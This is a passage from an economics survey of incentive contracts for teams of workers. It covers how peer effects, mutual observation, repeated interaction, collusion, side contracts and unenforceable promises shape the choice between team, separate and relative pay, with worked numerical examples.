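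The balance condition is easier to apply than it looks, because the principal can start from an existing contract and shift pay towards members for whom the product is higher. She does need to know roughly who affects whom, but moderate errors do little harm if spillovers are modest or the team is well connected. But if the team consists of two nearly separate groups with strong spillovers inside each, a small mistake can lead her to favour the wrong group. The results also assume that the members play the equilibrium that is best for her, an assumption that matters more when efforts are complements, as in the running example.

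Dasaratha and colleagues show that a stronger link between two members never makes the principal worse off, but can reduce a member's pay and wellbeing. In one example, a team has three risk-neutral members with equal standalone productivity. The link between members 1 and 2 has strength 1, the link between 1 and 3 has strength 0.8, and the link between 2 and 3 can vary. Under the best contract, the sum of colleagues' pay, weighted by the strength of the links to them, is the same for every paid member. While the link between 2 and 3 is weaker than 0.2, member 3 gets nothing and the other two split the incentive pay equally. If it strengthens to 0.4, the split becomes 45% for member 1, 39% for member 2 and 16% for member 3. Member 2's share falls because the principal moves some of it to member 3. Because members can lose pay in this way, they may refuse to build working relationships that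 would benefit the team, even when building them costs nothing.

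## Peer effects on output, cost and preferences

A fruit picker's effort may depend on who works beside him, even if they pick separate rows and neither directly affects the other's harvest. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (Claveria-Mayol, Milán and Oviedo-Dávila, 2024) cites a study by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul that found strong effects of this kind. Economists use the term "peer effects" for several mechanisms, which have different consequences for pay. The table lists four ways in which Anna's effort might affect Ben and shows whether, in each case, his output provides evidence of her effort beyond what her own output provides.

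| What Anna's effort changes | Example | Is Ben's output evidence of her effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's output, for a given effort of his | Her advertising brings him customers | Yes |
| Ben's cost of effort | Her energy makes his day less tiring | Only if he notices before he chooses his effort |
| Ben's feelings about pay or shirking | He resents earning less than she does | Not by itself |
| Ben's choice, because he sees hers | He stays late if she does | Yes, if he responds to what he sees |

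An effect on output is a technological link, which the last section covered. The other three can occur between agents who are technologically independent.

### When a colleague makes the work easier

Suppose Ben finds his work less tiring when Anna works hard, but they sell to separate customers and their luck is independent. They choose their efforts at the same time. In the proof that independent agents should have separate pay, each agent's cost of effort now also depends on the other's equilibrium effort, but nothing else changes. Ben responds to the effort he expects from Anna, so the probabilities of his outputs stay the same if she secretly slacks. The principal can therefore still replace wages for Anna that depend on Ben's output with wages that don't.

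However, the peer effect does change how strong each agent's own incentive should be. In the linear model used earlier, let Anna's effort cost her a₁²/2 and Ben's cost him a₂²/2 − h·a₁a₂, so that each unit of her effort lowers his marginal cost by h. Each agent's pay is a salary plus a share v of his or her own output. Anna chooses a₁ = v₁, and Ben chooses a₂ = v₂ + h·a₁. The best shares are

v₁ = (1 + h)/(1 + rσ² − h²) and v₂ = 1/(1 + rσ²).

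With r = 1, an output variance of 1 and h = 1/2, Anna should get 0.86 of her output and Ben 0.5 of his. A stronger incentive for Anna makes both of them work harder, and Ben's extra work has a low effort cost because Anna has made his work easier. The total surplus is 0.89, compared with 0.78 if each got half of their own output.

A share in Ben's sales would not motivate Anna, even though he works harder when he expects her to work hard. Her actual effort does not change what he expects, so it cannot raise his sales. In *Moral Hazard with Network Effects*, Claveria Mayol (2024) studies many agents of this kind, with separate outputs and independent luck, and points out that making one agent's pay depend on another's output would only expose the first agent to more risk.

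Claveria-Mayol and colleagues derive the best incentives for any network of such influences. If output is risky enough, more central workers, meaning those with more direct and indirect influence, should always get stronger incentives. Otherwise, a less central worker may get stronger ones, because his incentives do more to lower the cost of motivating others. In a line of seven workers, for example, the third can get stronger incentives than the first, who is more central.

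In the main model of Claveria-Mayol and colleagues, every worker gets a share of total output. They show that the best shares are the same if each worker gets a share of his own output instead. This assumes that total output is no noisier than one worker's own output. If the total is the sum of Anna's and Ben's outputs, it has twice the variance, and paying both of them a share of it reduces the surplus from 0.89 to 0.58.

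#### The risk that both will shirk

As with complementary work, both agents may shirk under separate pay if each expects the other to shirk. In the running example, suppose work costs an agent 0.2 if his colleague works and 0.3 if the colleague shirks. A separate bonus of 0.5 is then enough only if the colleague works.

The principal could pay one agent just over 0.75, so that he works whatever he expects the other to do, and the other just over 0.5, since he can then count on the first to work. This raises the expected cost for the pair from 0.80 to about 1.00. As before, the principal does better by paying more for succeeding alone. If the contract pays slightly more than 0.375 for joint success and 1 for succeeding alone, each agent works whatever the other does, and the expected cost for the pair is about 0.80. This contract is RPE, although Ben's output is still not evidence of Anna's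 effort. With risk-averse agents, the principal would have to weigh the benefit of making each agent work whatever the other does against the cost of the extra noise in their pay.

### Influential agents and joint output

Edmans, Goldstein and Zhu (2013), in *Contracting With Synergies*, study cost effects among agents who work on a single project. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, so she has to use group pay. With two agents, the chance of success is the average of their efforts p₁ and p₂, and success is worth 1. Agent 1's cost of effort is

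¼p₁²(1 − h₂₁p₂),

where h₂₁ measures the influence of agent 2 on agent 1. Agent 2's cost has the same form. Edmans and colleagues call the sum of the two influences the synergy between the agents.

Suppose Anna has an influence of 0.4 on Ben, and Ben has none on her. Without any influence, the principal could have each agent choose an effort of 0.25 and pay each 0.25 if the project succeeds. With Anna's influence, the principal wants an effort of 0.272 from both, and pays Anna 0.272 and Ben 0.243 for success. Anna needs higher pay for the same effort because Ben doesn't lower her costs. Her effort is more useful than Ben's because it lowers his costs, but this also makes his effort cheaper to induce. Edmans and colleagues note that these two effects cancel exactly only because of the functional forms they chose.

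Edmans and colleagues argue that higher pay causes the influential agent to internalise her effect on her colleague. This is true only in a loose sense. Anna works harder because success is worth more to her, but she still ignores Ben's costs. They contrast this with complementarity in output, which agents take into account without any change in their contracts because their pay depends on output. In their example, stronger complementarity raises both agents' efforts but leaves their pay for success at 0.25 each.

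Influential agents also get higher pay when each agent's output is separate. Suppose each agent's output succeeds with a probability equal to his or her effort, and each success is worth 0.5. With the same costs as before, the best separate bonuses are 0.293 for Anna and 0.25 for Ben. Anna's bonus is still larger, although Ben now exerts more effort (0.65 compared with 0.59). The principal's expected profit is 0.28, compared with 0.13 when she can see only the joint result.

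Edmans and colleagues' most striking result depends on joint output. In a team of three, if the synergy between two agents exceeds the sum of the other two synergies, the third agent should get no pay and do no work, even if he is just as productive as the others. With joint output, inducing even a little effort from him is expensive, because the principal has to pay his reward whenever the others bring about success. If she could pay him for his own successes, a little effort would cost her almost nothing. Edmans and colleagues apply the result to divisions of a company and acknowledge that it assumes the company cannot pay a division for its own performance alone.

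### When agents see each other work

The argument for separate pay under cost effects assumes that Ben chooses his effort before he can tell how hard Anna has worked. Edmans and colleagues assume the same, and give the example of a chief executive who commits to a business trip before finding out how well it has been prepared. But people whose work has become easier will often notice in time to adjust their effort.

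In the running example, suppose Anna acts first and her work costs her 0.2. Ben learns whether she worked before he chooses, and his work costs him 0.2 if she did and 0.3 if she shirked. With a separate bonus of 0.5, he works only if she has. The probability that both succeed is therefore 0.64 if Anna works and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if she shirks. This gives joint success a likelihood ratio of 4, compared with 2 for her own success. A bonus of 0.2/(0.64 − 0.16) = 0.417 for joint success is enough to make her work, and the expected payment is 0.267 instead of 0.40. Ben's pay can stay separate because Anna acts before him and cannot respond to his choice.

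#### The threat of a colleague's response

In *Co-location and Incentives*, Winter (2006) asks how much a principal gains when workers can see each other, as in an open-plan office. In his simplest example, a project needs two tasks to succeed, each done by a different agent. A task succeeds for certain if its agent works, and with probability q if he shirks. The principal sees only whether the whole project succeeds. If neither agent can see the other's effort, each needs a reward of c/(1 − q) when the project succeeds, where c is the cost of effort. If agent 2 sees what agent 1 did before choosing his own effort, agent 2 still needs c/(1 − q), but agent 1 needs only c/(1 − q²), because agent 2 will shirk if agent 1 does. With c = 0.2 and q = 0.5, agent 1's reward falls from 0.40 to 0.267.

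With more agents, it is enough for each to see the agent before him. If the first of three agents shirks, the second sees this and shirks, and then so does the third. With the same numbers and a project of three tasks, the rewards along the chain are 0.229, 0.267 and 0.40, for a total of 0.90, compared with 1.20 if nobody can see anyone else. Agents early in the chain need less pay because more colleagues would react to their shirking. Winter also shows that the principal gains even if agents see each other only some of the time. If agent 2 in the two-agent example has an even chance of seeing agent 1's effort, agent 1's reward is 0.32.

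The threat is credible only if the agents' efforts are complements. In the example, an agent who has seen his colleague shirk has less reason to work, since the project will probably fail anyway. If the efforts were substitutes, he would have more reason to work, so agent 1 could shirk without causing others to shirk. Winter finds that the principal gains nothing from letting agents see each other when efforts are substitutes, unless she relies on threats they would not want to carry out. He concludes that people who work on different stages of the same product should sit together. In his example, a sandwich kitchen should team a bread cutter with a mayonnaise spreader and a turkey slicer rather than with two other bread cutters.

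#### Independent agents who can see each other

Winter's principal has to use group pay because she sees only the joint result. But his mechanism can also make group pay worthwhile when she sees each agent's output and the agents are technologically independent. In a version of the running example without cost effects, Ben sees Anna's effort before he chooses his own. If the principal pays them separately, Ben ignores what he sees, and the pair costs her 0.80. If she instead pays Ben the earlier bonus of 0.625 for joint success, he works if Anna has worked and shirks if Anna has shirked.

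Because Ben now responds to Anna's effort, his output is evidence of it. The principal can motivate Anna with a bonus of 0.417 for joint success, at an expected cost of 0.267. Ben's bonus has an expected cost of 0.40, the same as under separate pay, so the two bonuses together cost 0.667 instead of 0.80. Slightly larger bonuses also remove the risk that both agents will shirk, since Anna knows that Ben will work if she does.

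The agents are still technologically independent, but the theorem on separate pay does not apply because it assumes Ben cannot respond to Anna's effort. Joint pay is useful here because it gives him a reason to respond. The scheme would be less attractive if the agents were risk-averse.

### Peer pressure and comparisons of performance

Some peer effects work through feelings. Edmans and colleagues say that Kandel and Lazear's 1992 work on peer pressure, in which one agent's effort affects other agents' utility, is more about how to model such pressure than about the best contract. In the running example, suppose that shame lowers an agent's utility by 0.05 if he shirks while his colleague works. The smallest separate bonus that makes him work falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and his expected pay falls from 0.40 to 0.30. This shame acts like an extra cost of shirking, so it lowers the bonus but gives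 the principal no reason to link the agents' pay.

Linked pay may itself create the peer pressure, however. Under separate bonuses, Ben has little reason to reproach Anna for shirking because he loses nothing, whereas under a team bonus her shirking costs him money. If shame arose only under the team bonus, a bonus of 0.469 for joint success would make both agents work at an expected cost of 0.30 each, compared with 0.40 under separate pay. This works only if colleagues can tell who shirked and are willing to say so.

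Agents may also care how their results compare. In *Peer Effects and Incentives*, Kräkel (2014) models two agents with independent tasks who enjoy outperforming each other and dislike being outperformed. If they choose their efforts simultaneously, the best contracts can still be separate, because the principal cannot change these feelings through pay. In the running example, suppose an agent gains 0.05 from outperforming his colleague and loses 0.10 from being outperformed. If his colleague works, success is worth an extra 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09 to him, so the separate bonus can fall to 0.41, at an expected cost of 0.328.

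Kräkel finds that the principal always benefits from such comparisons when agents have limited liability and earn rents. Rivalry makes the agents worse off on average, but they stay because of the rents they were already earning. If their pay were only just enough to make them take the job, she would have to compensate them for the rivalry, and the comparisons could hurt her.

The conclusion changes if Ben sees Anna's result before he chooses his effort. If she has succeeded, a bonus of 0.40 is enough to make him work, because he also wants to avoid being outperformed. If she has failed, his only added motive is the prospect of outperforming her, and he needs 0.45. The best bonus therefore depends on her result because it changes how much he wants to succeed, even though it is not evidence of his effort. A single bonus would have to be 0.45 to make him work in both cases, which would raise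 his expected pay from 0.328 to 0.36.

### Dislike of unequal pay and the pursuit of status

When agents compare their pay instead of their results, the principal controls what they compare. Such comparisons violate the theorem's third premise, that agents care only about their own pay and effort, and can justify linking pay even if agents choose their efforts simultaneously. Kräkel cites a 2010 paper by Englmaier and Wambach, who found that team pay is best for agents with independent tasks if they dislike inequality strongly enough.

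Itoh (2004), Rey-Biel (2008) and Bartling (2011) also studied contracts for agents who care about each other's pay. Fleckinger and colleagues use Itoh's formulation, in which an agent who earns w while his colleague earns w′ values his pay at

w − α · max(w′ − w, 0) − λα · max(w − w′, 0).

The parameter α measures how much an agent dislikes each dollar by which he is behind. If λ is positive, he also dislikes being ahead, which economists call inequity aversion. If λ is negative, he enjoys being ahead and so seeks status. Fleckinger and colleagues report that strong enough inequity aversion favours JPE and status-seeking favours RPE.

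In the running example, suppose every agent loses 0.20 for each dollar he is behind. An inequity-averse agent also loses 0.10 for each dollar he is ahead, while a status-seeking agent gains 0.20. The table gives each agent's expected pay if the principal uses the smallest bonus that makes both agents work and adds a fixed salary if the job would otherwise be worth less than the outside option.

| Agents | Outside option | Bonus for joint success (JPE) | Separate bonus (IPE) | Bonus for succeeding alone (RPE) |
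|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 or 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Status-seeking | 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Status-seeking | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Inequity-averse | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Status-seeking makes RPE attractive because an agent who succeeds alone gets both the bonus and the pleasure of being ahead, while one who fails alone suffers from being behind. With an outside option of zero, a bonus of 1.25 for succeeding alone is enough, whereas selfish agents need 2.5. Expected pay falls to 0.20, the cost of effort, so the agents earn no rent.

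Inequity aversion favours JPE only when the outside option is 0.2. Expected pay must then cover the cost of effort, the outside option and the agents' expected loss from unequal pay. A bonus for joint success avoids this loss because it always gives both agents the same wage, and no other contract can cost less than 0.40. Separate bonuses produce unequal pay whenever only one agent succeeds, and the principal must compensate both agents for that risk in advance.

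When the outside option is zero, the agents' rents outweigh their discomfort with unequal pay, and the principal can use their fear of falling behind as an incentive at no extra cost. A dollar of expected pay then provides more incentive as a reward for succeeding alone than for joint success, unless being ahead hurts more than p₁/(1 − p₁) times as much as being behind (four times in the running example). Whether dislike of inequality leads to team pay therefore depends on the agents' outside option as well as on how strong the dislike is.

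These preferences can also weaken the case for relative pay when agents face a common shock. Claveria Mayol notes that Bartling's agents have correlated outputs, so relative pay reduces their exposure to risk. But it also makes their wages less equal. If the shock is small and the agents dislike inequality enough, compensating them for unequal pay can cost more than filtering out the shock saves.

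## Agents who cooperate and principals whose promises are in doubt

In the last section, team pay helped because Anna acted first and Ben saw what she did. When colleagues share an office for years, team pay can help without that order of moves, because Ben can respond next month if Anna shirks this month. The fourth premise of the theorem on separate pay rules out such responses, and the fifth rules out a principal who might break her promises or has a hidden action of her own. This section still assumes that the agents' outputs are independent, but dropping either premise can make linked pay worthwhile. Cooperation between agents tends to favour team bonuses, while doubts about the principal usually favour paying agents by comparison with each other.

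### Colleagues who expect to keep working together

Che and Yoo objected that much of incentive theory describes single-transaction relationships. In their model, two agents work together period after period and see each other's effort, which the principal cannot see. She commits at the outset to one contract for all periods.

Suppose that in the running example she pays each agent a bonus B only when both succeed. Each agent works as long as both have always worked, and if either of them ever shirks, both shirk from then on. The discount factor δ measures how much they care about the future, so that a payoff of 1 next period is worth δ today. An agent keeps working if

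0.64B − 0.2 ≥ (1 − δ) · 0.32B + δ · 0.16B.

The left side is his average payoff per period if both always work. On the right, he shirks once while his colleague works, when the chance of joint success is 0.32, and then both shirk in every later period, when it is 0.16. The smallest bonus that satisfies the condition is

B = 0.2/(0.32 + 0.16δ).

At δ = 0 the bonus is 0.625, the same as for agents who meet only once. At δ = 0.5 the bonus is 0.5 and each agent's expected pay is 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32, compared with 0.40 under separate pay. As δ approaches 1, expected pay falls towards 0.267.

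The threat to shirk is credible because an agent who expects his colleague to shirk does better by shirking too. With a bonus of 0.5, working would raise his expected bonus by only 0.08 and cost him 0.2. Mutual shirking was a weakness of the team bonus when the agents met only once, but here it helps the principal because the agents can use it to punish each other. The agents could still both shirk from the start, but the model assumes that they coordinate on working, which gives each of them 0.12 per period instead of 0.08.

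Separate pay offers no such punishment, since Anna loses nothing when Ben shirks. The bonus for joint success gives each agent a stake in the other's behaviour, so they partly discipline each other. The resulting saving can outweigh the advantage that a mild common shock gives RPE. In the earlier example with γ = 0.04, where RPE costs 0.30, a formula in Fleckinger and colleagues implies that the repeated team bonus is cheaper when δ exceeds about 0.83.

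#### Taking turns

Repetition does not help a principal who pays agents by comparing their results. Under the bonus of 2.5 for succeeding alone, Ben hurts Anna most by working, which he already does, so he has no further punishment to threaten her with.

Worse, the agents can use their long relationship against the principal. Each nets 0.20 per period if both work. If they take turns, the one who works nets 1.00 and the one who rests gets 0.20, so each averages about 0.60. The resting agent gives up nothing, because he would also net 0.20 by working. Even impatient agents can keep up this arrangement.

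Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, points out that collusion between agents can make separate pay better than pay based on comparing their performance, even when a common shock would otherwise favour comparison. Separate pay gives agents no reason to collude, although it doesn't filter out the shock or encourage them to monitor each other.

Turn-taking can also undermine a team bonus when the agents' efforts are close substitutes. In one of Glover's examples, two managers have a joint project that succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.7 if one works and 0.3 if neither does. Work costs 1. With a bonus of 2 each, each manager gets 0.6 per period if both work or both shirk, but an average of 0.9 if they alternate. If they are very patient, the principal has to raise the bonus to 5 to stop them from alternating. Glover compares them to students who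 take turns doing group projects. He suggests that a professor could require a joint presentation as well as a paper, so that each student's work becomes necessary.

#### When the relationship has an end

Colleagues who know when they will part may still be able to discipline each other, even though they cannot threaten to shirk for ever, as Arya, Fellingham and Glover showed in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* (1997). In one of their examples, the principal has uncorrelated measures of two managers' performance but does best to base each manager's pay on both. This gives each manager a reason to monitor the other and a way to punish him.

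Glover's version of the model has two periods and risk-neutral managers. Applied to the running example without discounting, it gives the following contract.

- In the first period, each agent gets 0.417 if both succeed. This makes working together as good for them as shirking together, and the expected cost is 0.267 per agent. But an agent who shirks while his colleague works gains 0.067.
- In the second period, each agent gets 0.417 if both succeed and another 0.167 for his own success. This costs 0.40 per agent, like any contract that motivates agents who have no future together. If both work they net 0.20 each, and if both shirk they get 0.133.

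Both working and both shirking are equilibria in the second period. The agents can therefore agree to work in the second period if both worked in the first, and to shirk otherwise. An agent who shirked in the first period would then lose 0.067 in the second, exactly what he gained by shirking. Over the two periods, each agent costs the principal 0.667, compared with 0.80 under separate pay.

A larger team component in the second period would make the punishment harsher than necessary. It would also expose the agents to more noise if they were risk-averse, so the principal should make the team component only as large as the punishment requires. The contract therefore shifts towards individual pay as the relationship nears its end, and pay becomes more sensitive to results. Glover notes that this is consistent with Gibbons and Murphy's finding that explicit incentives are strongest for managers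 near retirement, although career concerns could also explain the finding.

Ben also loses 0.067 when he punishes Anna. Glover acknowledges that if the agents can be relied on to choose the best equilibrium at the start, it is not obvious why they would choose a worse one after one of them shirks. He replies that people may well behave differently after a colleague has broken an understanding, and that theories of infinitely repeated games often rely on the same kind of punishment.

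### Enforceable agreements between agents

Before economists modelled repeated work explicitly, they often assumed that agents could sign binding agreements with each other. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), Ramakrishnan and Thakor (1991) and Itoh (1993) studied these side contracts. Their results depend on what the agreements can cover.

#### Agreements about effort and money

If the agents see each other's effort and can contract on it, they choose both efforts to maximise their total payoff and divide the money as they like. The principal in effect employs a single agent with two tasks. Suppose she pays the pair W when both tasks succeed. She must deter them from agreeing that one will shirk, which requires 0.32W ≥ 0.2, or that both will, which requires 0.48W ≥ 0.4. The second condition is stricter, so the lowest W that works is 0.833, or 0.417 each. Expected pay is 0.267 per agent.

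Repeated play approached this limit as δ rose to 1. A very patient agent compares working together for ever with shirking together for ever, as does a pair with a binding agreement. Joint success is four times as likely if both work as if both shirk (0.64 against 0.16), whereas one agent's success is only twice as likely if that agent works. The bonus for joint success is therefore a more efficient incentive for a pair that decides together than for two agents who decide separately.

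RPE fails with such a pair. Exactly one of them succeeds 32% of the time if both work and 48% of the time if both shirk, so a bonus of any size for succeeding alone would reward them for shirking. According to Fleckinger and colleagues, a principal who can choose how closely her agents work together should therefore make that choice along with the pay scheme, keeping them apart under RPE and bringing them together under JPE.

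Risk-averse agents also gain by sharing risk. In the linear model used earlier, with an output variance of 1 and r = 1, separate pay gives each agent half of his own output, for a surplus of 0.25 per agent. If the agents can contract with each other on effort, they can pool their pay without weakening their incentives, which halves the risk each bears. The principal can then raise their share of output to two-thirds, and the surplus per agent rises to 0.33. She does not need to offer a team contract, because she can pay each agent a commission on his own output and let them pool it.

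#### Agreements about money alone

The benefit disappears if the agents cannot see each other's effort and can only agree to exchange money. In the linear model, two agents with separate commissions would still insure each other by swapping a third of their commissions. This makes both better off given the contract, but each then keeps only two-thirds of the reward for his own effort and works less. Even if the principal anticipates this and raises the commission, the surplus is 0.22 per agent, lower than if the agents could make no agreement.

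Fleckinger and colleagues explain why such side agreements never help the principal. The agents know no more about each other's effort than she does, and they can only redistribute what she pays them, so she could have offered the resulting payments directly. But a side agreement can undo a contract that would otherwise have been best.

Pay based on comparison is again the most vulnerable to side deals between agents. Suppose that, under the bonus of 2.5 for succeeding alone, the agents agree that a winner will pay the loser at least 1. It is then an equilibrium for both to shirk, even though neither can see what the other does, and each gets 0.60 instead of 0.20. Risk-neutral agents with a bonus for joint success have no reason to make such a deal, because they are already best off when both work.

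#### Could the principal simply ask?

If the agents see each other's effort, the principal could ask each whether the other worked. She could pay Anna 0.20 if Ben reports that she worked, and add a small bet on Anna's result to Ben's pay so that he does best by telling the truth. Fleckinger and colleagues show that such a scheme can leave the agents no rent, so expected pay falls to 0.20, the cost of effort. But agents who can agree on their efforts can also agree on their reports, so both would shirk and report that the other worked. The team bonus costs more but does not depend on what the agents report.

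Binding side contracts are a strong assumption, since courts are unlikely to enforce an agreement about how hard two colleagues will work. Glover quotes Tirole's observation that organisations routinely prohibit side contracts and that repeated interaction often enforces them. He therefore reads Itoh's model as shorthand for repeated work. On this reading, the principal would pay 0.267 if her agents were very patient, but should expect to pay closer to 0.40 in a new team or one with high turnover.

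### A principal with work of her own

The developer of a shopping mall affects the sales of every shop by keeping the building clean and providing parking. The shopkeepers cannot observe everything the developer does, so there is moral hazard on both sides. Fleckinger and colleagues, adapting a model by Gupta and Romano, show that this favours relative performance evaluation (RPE) even if the agents' projects are independent.

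In the running example, suppose each success is worth 1.2 to the principal. An agent who works succeeds with probability 0.8 if she helps, as before, but only 0.6 if she doesn't. Her help therefore raises the expected value of the two agents' output by 0.48. The table shows how much of that increase she keeps after paying the agents, who work because they expect her to help.

| What earns the bonus | Total wages if she helps | Total wages if she does not | Her gain from helping, before its cost |
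|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeding together (JPE) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Succeeding (IPE) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Succeeding while the colleague fails (RPE) | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.88 |

If helping costs the principal 0.40, it is worth doing, but she will help only under relative performance evaluation (RPE). Under separate pay, she owes a bonus for each extra success her help produces. A team bonus discourages her more, because her help makes joint success much more common. Under RPE she pays more when she does not help, because one agent is then more likely to succeed while the other fails. This incentive can be too strong, since she would help at any cost up to 0.88. She could correct this by mixing RPE with separate pay.

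Al-Najjar (1997), in *Incentive Contracts in Two-Sided Moral Hazards with Multiple Agents*, shows that the result does not depend on a shared input. In his model, a principal deals with N agents who have no technological or informational links. Her costs are additive across agents, no common uncertainty affects their performance, and she can treat each agent differently. Separate contracts are still suboptimal, and when N is large, the best contracts almost eliminate her incentive problem.

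A large sales force illustrates how this is possible. Suppose a company has 10,000 salespeople and ought to train them all. Training raises each one's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8. The company promises to pay everyone a large sum if fewer than 78% succeed. If it trains them all, it will almost never have to pay. If it neglects more than a tenth of them, it will more likely than not have to. No single salesperson can noticeably affect the percentage, so each one's incentive to work still comes from their own bonus, and the group's results are evidence of the company's effort rather than of any one agent's. The promise would be dangerous, however, if the salespeople could agree to shirk together and collect the money.

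Al-Najjar finds that simple statistical contracts are approximately optimal in large teams and that their outcomes look the same as those of separate contracts. In the sales example, the company almost never pays the penalty, so an outsider who saw only the wages would conclude that it paid each person separately. He argues that this justifies using the standard model of separate contracts even where the principal's own hidden action matters.

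### Promises that no court enforces

A manager often judges work by impressions that no outsider could check. If only she sees the results and the relationship is short, a promised bonus for success is worthless because she will always report failure. She can still run a tournament if everyone knows she has to pay the prize to somebody, since lying about who won saves her nothing. In the running example, the prize of 1 costs her 0.50 per agent, which is more than an enforceable separate bonus would cost but may be the best she can credibly offer. Bonus pools work the same way. As Glover explains, the company ties the size of the pool to something verifiable, such as its earnings, and uses its judgement only to divide it.

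In a longer relationship, the agents may also see the results, even if they could not prove them in court. The principal then has a reason to pay because the agents will stop working for her if she does not. Economists call such an arrangement a relational contract. Suppose that cheating one agent costs her the trust of both. Her promise is credible only if, for every combination of results,

total bonuses due ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × expected profit per period.

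The right side is the present value of profit from next period on. Only the largest total matters, even if she rarely has to pay it.

The table gives the lowest discount factor at which each contract is credible when each success is worth 1.2. The principal and the agents have the same discount factor. Except in the fourth row, each contract has an expected cost of 0.40 per agent, and the agents are assumed to act separately.

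| What earns the bonus | Bonus | Largest total | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeding while the colleague fails | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| Succeeding together | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| Succeeding | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Succeeding together, if the agents monitor each other | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.45 |
| A single prize, split if both succeed and withheld if both fail | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.43 |

The single prize is the easiest promise to keep because the principal owes the same total whether one agent succeeds or both do. It is a form of RPE, since an agent gets the whole prize if he succeeds alone and half if both succeed. Its advantage depends on both agents leaving if the principal cheats either of them. If only the cheated agent would leave, the principal would be tempted to withhold a prize of 0.833 unless δ was at least 0.60.

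Kvaløy and Olsen (2019), in *Relational Contracts, Multiple Agents, and Correlated Outputs*, trace this argument to a 2002 paper by Levin. He showed that when agents are risk-neutral and their outputs are independent, the best relational contract pays a bonus to at most one of them. With identical agents, the bonus goes to the one with the highest output, if that output exceeds a threshold. Rivalry is useful here because the principal can credibly promise only a limited amount of bonus money and can spend all of it on the best result, even though rivalry provides no useful information.

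Fleckinger and colleagues conclude that unenforceable promises tilt pay towards RPE, but they don't favour every form of it. In the table, a bonus paid only when an agent succeeds alone is the hardest promise to keep. Success is so common that this bonus is payable only 16% of the time, so it has to be very large. If agents who work succeed less than two-thirds of the time, the promise is easier to keep than one of a bonus for joint success.

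Kvaløy and Olsen find that the modified tournament becomes more effective as the number of independent agents rises. Each agent is less likely to win, but the principal can offer a larger prize because she would lose more future profit by breaking her promise. If she can observe only total output, she has to pay every agent a bonus when that total exceeds a threshold. In a larger team, each agent has less influence on whether the team reaches the threshold, and she cannot compensate by raising everyone's bonus. Large teams of independent agents therefore perform badly under relational contracts when nobody can measure individual output.

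#### When a team bonus is easier to promise

Kim and Vikander (2011), in *Team-Based Incentives in Problem-Solving Organizations*, come to a different conclusion. Their agents work independently on a problem, such as a research question. An agent solves it with probability p if he works and never if he shirks. The principal gets a value K if anyone solves it, and nothing extra if several do. She can pay a bonus only to the agents who solved the problem, or to every agent whenever anyone solves it. The agents see each other's effort and respond to shirking by shirking from then on.

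When contracts are enforceable, individual bonuses are always better. Since a shirker never succeeds, a bonus of c/p on average just covers the agent's effort cost and leaves him no rent. A team bonus gives him a rent because he can benefit from his colleagues' work. When promises are unenforceable, however, a team bonus can be an easier promise to keep because the principal pays smaller amounts more often.

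Suppose there are two agents, with p = 0.2, δ = 0.7, K = 1 and an effort cost of 0.06. The individual bonus has to be 0.30, so the principal would owe 0.60 if both agents solved the problem. Her future profits would be worth only 0.56, so the agents won't believe she would pay. The team bonus is 0.20 each, or 0.40 in total, which is less than the 0.50 her future profits would then be worth. She can therefore motivate the agents only with the team bonus, although it costs her 0.144 per period instead of 0.12.

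Kim and Vikander show that the principal prefers team pay to individual pay only if p < δ/(1 + δ), which is 0.41 here, and only for intermediate effort costs. If effort costs are low, she can credibly promise individual bonuses, and if they are too high, she can't credibly promise either kind of bonus. In the running example, where success is common, paying both agents whenever either succeeds would be a poor incentive, because an agent who shirked while his colleague worked would lower his chance of a bonus only from 96% to 88%.

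Team pay can also let the principal employ more people. In one of Kim and Vikander's examples, she can motivate four agents with individual bonuses and six with team bonuses. She still prefers individual bonuses because the agents' rents under team pay would cost her more than the extra output is worth to her. She therefore uses team pay less often than would be efficient.

#### Why the two results differ

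Levin's argument for relative performance evaluation (RPE) and Kim and Vikander's argument for team pay rest on the same limit on total bonuses. They reach different conclusions partly because they consider different team bonuses. A bonus for joint success concentrates the principal's payments in the periods when both agents succeed, whereas Kim and Vikander's bonus spreads them over every period when at least one agent succeeds. More importantly, Kim and Vikander exclude RPE from the schemes they compare.

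In the example with two problem-solvers, RPE would cost the principal less than their team bonus. The principal could pay each agent 0.276 if both solved the problem, or 0.316 to an agent who solved it alone. The largest total payment would be 0.552, just within the limit, and expected pay would be about 0.123 per period. The agents would have no reason to take turns. Kim and Vikander also consider contracts that combine individual and team bonuses. The best of these would cost 0.127, less than the pure team bonus but slightly more than RPE.

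They leave out relative performance evaluation because it can damage morale, encourage sabotage and collusion, and make people reluctant to work with able colleagues. Individual and team pay, by contrast, are both widely used by firms. Their result therefore supports team pay over individual pay where such problems make comparing agents unattractive.

In the running example, collusion is a more serious obstacle to comparing the agents. If they could take turns, the single prize would have to rise from 0.833 to 2.5 to keep both of them working. A principal who doubts that her agents will compete may therefore prefer a bonus for joint success. If the agents monitor each other, that bonus is almost as easy to promise as the single prize, and it costs only about 0.33 per agent at δ = 0.45.

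Glover describes work with Xue on a principal who must both keep her promises credible and prevent her agents from colluding. If she is patient enough, she can use a team bonus as though a court enforced it. If she is very impatient, her promises are credible only if she pays out a fixed pool. If her patience is in between, the best contract may pay the agents something even when both fail. This keeps each agent's reward for succeeding the same whatever his colleague's result, so it costs the principal as much to stop the agents from shirking together as to stop them from taking turns shirking.

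### Agents who can take their output elsewhere

Agents' promises can also be in doubt. A consultant who has won over a client may leave and take the client with him, and a programmer may sell code to a competitor. If a successful agent can sell his output for s, the principal has to pay him at least s whenever he succeeds, even when his colleague fails. Fleckinger and colleagues show that this pushes the best contract towards separate pay.

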